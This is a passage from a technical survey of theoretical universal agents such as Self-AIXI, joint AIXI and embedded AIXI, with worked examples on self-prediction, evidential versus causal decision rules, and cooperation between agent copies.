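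Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, therefore has an anytime algorithm that uses random numbers. Nobody has shown that exact AIXI has one. Like AIXI, reflective AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, but its hypotheses can also include other agents like itself.

### Self-AIXI

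AIXI searches through all its possible future actions at every step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies:

ζ(a_t | h) = Σ_p ω(p | h) × p(a_t | h).

Here ω(p | h) is the current weight of policy p. After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by p(a_t | h) / ζ(a_t | h). Self-AIXI updates the policy mixture using only actions and the environment mixture using only percepts.

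For each possible action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI makes the same comparison but assumes it will take the best possible action at every later step.

Suppose ζ at first predicts random behaviour. Self-AIXI then chooses the best action to take before a series of random ones. As ζ learns to predict the improved action at every step, Self-AIXI chooses its next action based on those predictions, so it in effect looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. The game-playing program MuZero also learns to predict the moves that its own search selects.

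Self-AIXI can rule out an excellent policy because it once acted differently from that policy. This could be a serious loss for AIXItl, which has to follow one of the policies on its list. But Self-AIXI only needs the mixture ζ to predict its own actions, and a policy that has already predicted them wrongly is a poor guide to what it will do next. It searches for a better action outside the mixture.

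Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better than the AIXI approximation in three and equally well in the other two.

The 2023 paper also proved that Self-AIXI's expected value under ξ approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. One condition, called a grain of truth, is that Self-AIXI's class of policies includes its own policy. The paper gave no example of such a class, but reflective oracles provide one.

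The other condition, which the paper calls "sensible off-policy", concerns the gap between the best achievable value and the value that ζ predicts. On average, the largest gap that any single action could lead to must be at most 1 + α times the gap after the agent's own action, where γ(1 + α) is less than 1. The proof then has two steps:

1. ζ learns to predict the agent's actions, so choosing the best next action eventually improves on ζ's prediction by less than any β > 0, on average.
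2. The gap in value is then less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)), which tends to zero with β.

This condition is hard for a patient agent to meet. With γ = 0.99, α must be below about 0.0101, so the gap after the worst action can be only about 1% larger than the gap after the agent's own action.

### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by Diffractor, of how the condition can fail. An agent that is an excellent swimmer is on an island. It can stay there or jump into the water, and once in the water it can swim to a better island or sink.

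Suppose that staying earns 0.5 per step. Jumping takes one step and earns nothing, swimming earns 1 at every step from then on, and sinking earns 0 forever. Suppose also that ζ expects the agent to stay on the island, and gives it only a 40% chance of swimming if it ever jumps. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

| | Best achievable value | Value that ζ predicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After staying for a step | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
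| After jumping | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Self-AIXI values jumping at 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.40, so it stays. In the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim, so it is mistaken about its own behaviour. It never corrects this mistake, because policies that would swim and policies that would sink can predict the same behaviour on dry land. The gap is 22% larger after jumping than after staying, far more than the condition allows. AIXI would jump at once, because it plans to swim.

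Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this using dogmatic beliefs like those that Leike and Hutter had constructed for AIXI. They showed that for some universal machines and computable environments, Self-AIXI with a Solomonoff prior never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs. The result also covers agents that search any fixed number of steps ahead before they rely on self-prediction. A two-step search would be enough to cross this water, but not a channel where the agent must choose many times to keep swimming. If the search depth grows without limit, the agent approaches the best reply to its beliefs even without the extra condition.

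### Joint AIXI

A more direct approach is to apply Solomonoff's prior M to the whole sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, as if it were ordinary data. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts each percept with

M(e_t | h, a_t) = M(h a_t e_t) / M(h a_t)

and plans all its future actions using these predictions. A program that prints a wrong action drops out of M, even if it printed every percept correctly.

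Their main negative result concerns what may be the simplest possible environment. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. One short environment program describes this perfectly, so AIXI's mixture ξ always gives the rewards a total probability of at least that program's weight, whatever actions the agent takes. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI gives the rewards a total probability that tends to zero.

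The proof uses the incomputable sequence mentioned earlier, on which M's probability for bits that repeat the previous bit does not converge to 1. If M assigns the correct reward a probability of at most 0.9 infinitely often, the product of these probabilities tends to zero.

The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI's policy is not among its own hypotheses, so no standard result restricts what it does. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. In this environment, it could earn the maximum reward by always taking action 1, and M predicts that history well.

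The failure comes from silent programs, which stop printing output. Normalising M's predictions makes them accurate for every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. On the problematic sequence, M therefore gives the wrong reward almost no probability compared with the right one. The probability missing from M's predictions belongs mostly to the silent programs. Whether normalisation also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

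### When policy and environment are independent

An agent learns nothing about the environment from its own actions if its prior treats policies and environments as independent, so that each pair has weight w_p × w_q. The probability of a history then splits into one factor for the policies and one for the environments, and the policy factor cancels when the agent predicts a percept, as it does for AIXI. In the opening example, this would happen if all four weights were 0.25. Self-AIXI assumes this independence. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans optimally over universes with independent weights behaves just like one that treats its actions as inputs.

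They also prove that the weights from a Solomonoff prior are never independent, for any universal machine. Suppose the agent's program has 1,000 bits, and the environment contains a copy of the agent and takes 1,050 bits to describe. Describing them separately takes 2,050 bits, but describing them together may take only about 1,100, because the second copy of the agent can refer to the first. The combined universe then has about 2^950 times the weight that independence would give it.

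### Actions the agent almost never takes

To compare actions, an agent that treats them as evidence must ask what it would expect after each one. This works badly for an action that it is nearly sure not to take. Suppose left pays 0.5 and right pays 1 as long as the agent is working normally, while neither pays anything if it is faulty:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of pressing right | Product |
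|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.999999 | 10^−9 | about 10^−9 |
| Faulty | 0.000001 | 1/2 | 5 × 10^−7 |

The agent gives the faulty hypothesis one chance in a million, but if it pressed right, that hypothesis would have 99.8% of the weight. The agent therefore expects only 0.002 from the better button and presses left, which makes it even more confident that it always presses left. If it treated actions as inputs, it would expect almost 1 from the right button.

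If an agent assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, its prediction of what follows that action is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every history to have positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. A Solomonoff prior satisfies this condition. Wyeth notes that the case where learning drives an action's probability very close to zero is still an open problem.

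Taking a limit doesn't settle the matter either. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Suppose an agent is nearly sure that both will cooperate, and puts the remaining probability ε on one other outcome:

| Outcome with probability ε | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
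| Only the agent defects | 2 | 3 |

As ε tends to zero, both beliefs approach certainty that both players will cooperate. But an agent with the top-row belief should cooperate, while an agent with the bottom-row belief should defect.

### Agents that contain themselves in their hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues combine these ideas in a family of agents called embedded AIXI. The agents use a single mixture over universes and learn from both actions and percepts. With a reflective oracle, they can plan over an unlimited horizon, and their own policies still belong to the class. Their predictions then converge to the truth along the actual history, even if the universe contains several such agents learning about one another.

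One of the paper's examples shows how past actions can serve as evidence. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

Let s be the current probability that the other player is a copy. A copy does whatever the agent does, while an independent player's move does not depend on the agent's. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2s − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates once s is above 1/2.

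If α is 0.1, both agents start by defecting. Each round in which their moves match is evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first k rounds when the other player does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the players are copies are α to (1 − α)m_k. Both agents switch to cooperation once m_k falls below 1/9, and then cooperate forever. If policies that never stop defecting have at least 1/9 of the prior weight, the agents never cooperate.

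An agent of the older kind could behave the same way if it believed that its environment copies its action. It would then falsely believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that in general environments, the two kinds of agents can settle into the same patterns of behaviour. They argue that their explanation is more natural because a universe with two identical agents has a short description.

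The guarantee of accurate predictions still barely constrains the agents' beliefs about actions they do not take. For any environment and any deterministic policies, the agents can hold beliefs that make each agent's policy its best reply and are never contradicted by what happens. The dogmatic prior gave AIXI beliefs of this kind.

Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers queries about the mixture's own predictions, and it leaves out the probability of silent programs instead of assigning it arbitrarily. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can query the inductor only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore only approximate planning over a limited number of steps, though this number can grow over time.

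### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth proposed a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, which also uses a reflective oracle and a single mixture over actions and percepts. Like Self-AIXI, it looks only one step ahead and predicts its own later actions. The search is short because an agent may not control what it does later.

Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a cleaning robot that misbehaves in some rooms because radiation there flips bits in its memory. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms because it always plans to behave properly next time. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record that it misbehaves there, and stay out. Its estimates of each action's value become accurate if its policy and the faults are both computable with the oracle and every action always has some fixed chance of occurring by accident.

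The oracle also removes most of the difference between one joint mixture and two separate ones. A program can use Self-AIXI's mixture ζ for actions and its environment mixture for percepts, so the joint mixture includes this combination with some positive weight. Conversely, the separate mixtures include the joint mixture's predictions for actions and percepts. Each approach therefore assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and surroundings are linked, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not. But the fixed fraction may be tiny, so the two agents' predictions about an action they have never taken can still differ greatly.

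Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident it will keep following its own rule. The post now marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. The sink-or-swim example shows why an agent needs some trust of this kind. If it assumes it will carry out its plans, it jumps and swims, but it cannot learn that radiation will interfere with those plans.

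### Should an agent treat its actions as evidence?

The best argument for doing so is that similar agents behave similarly. An agent that knows what it would do in a new situation can predict what its copies would do there. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent using the joint prior predicts at least as well as one that treats policy and environment as independent, on average over universes drawn from the joint prior. But this average weights universes by the same prior the first agent uses, so the proof doesn't show that those weights are right.

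Unlike AIXI's environments, a universe can also contain a predictor that simulates the agent. But the agent still updates on what it observes, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The main argument against is that an action can be a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 1/2. In the agent's universes, agents call a mechanic 90% of the time if there is a fault and 10% of the time if there is none. Calling always raises the reward by 0.2:

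| | Fault | No fault | Expected, action as evidence | Expected, action as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Do not call | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The agent that treats its action as evidence does not call, although calling is better in both cases. Causal decision theory avoids this by updating on percepts but not on the agent's own actions. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it lets copies of an agent cooperate, and because it resembles current AI models that predict actions and observations in a single sequence.

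Learning its own policy helps the agent only with the action it expects to take. The fault is hidden, so a known policy would make the same choice with or without it, and the choice would no longer be evidence about the fault. But once the agent is nearly sure that it never calls, its prediction about calling comes from the few remaining universes in which it does call, and in most of those the machine has a fault.
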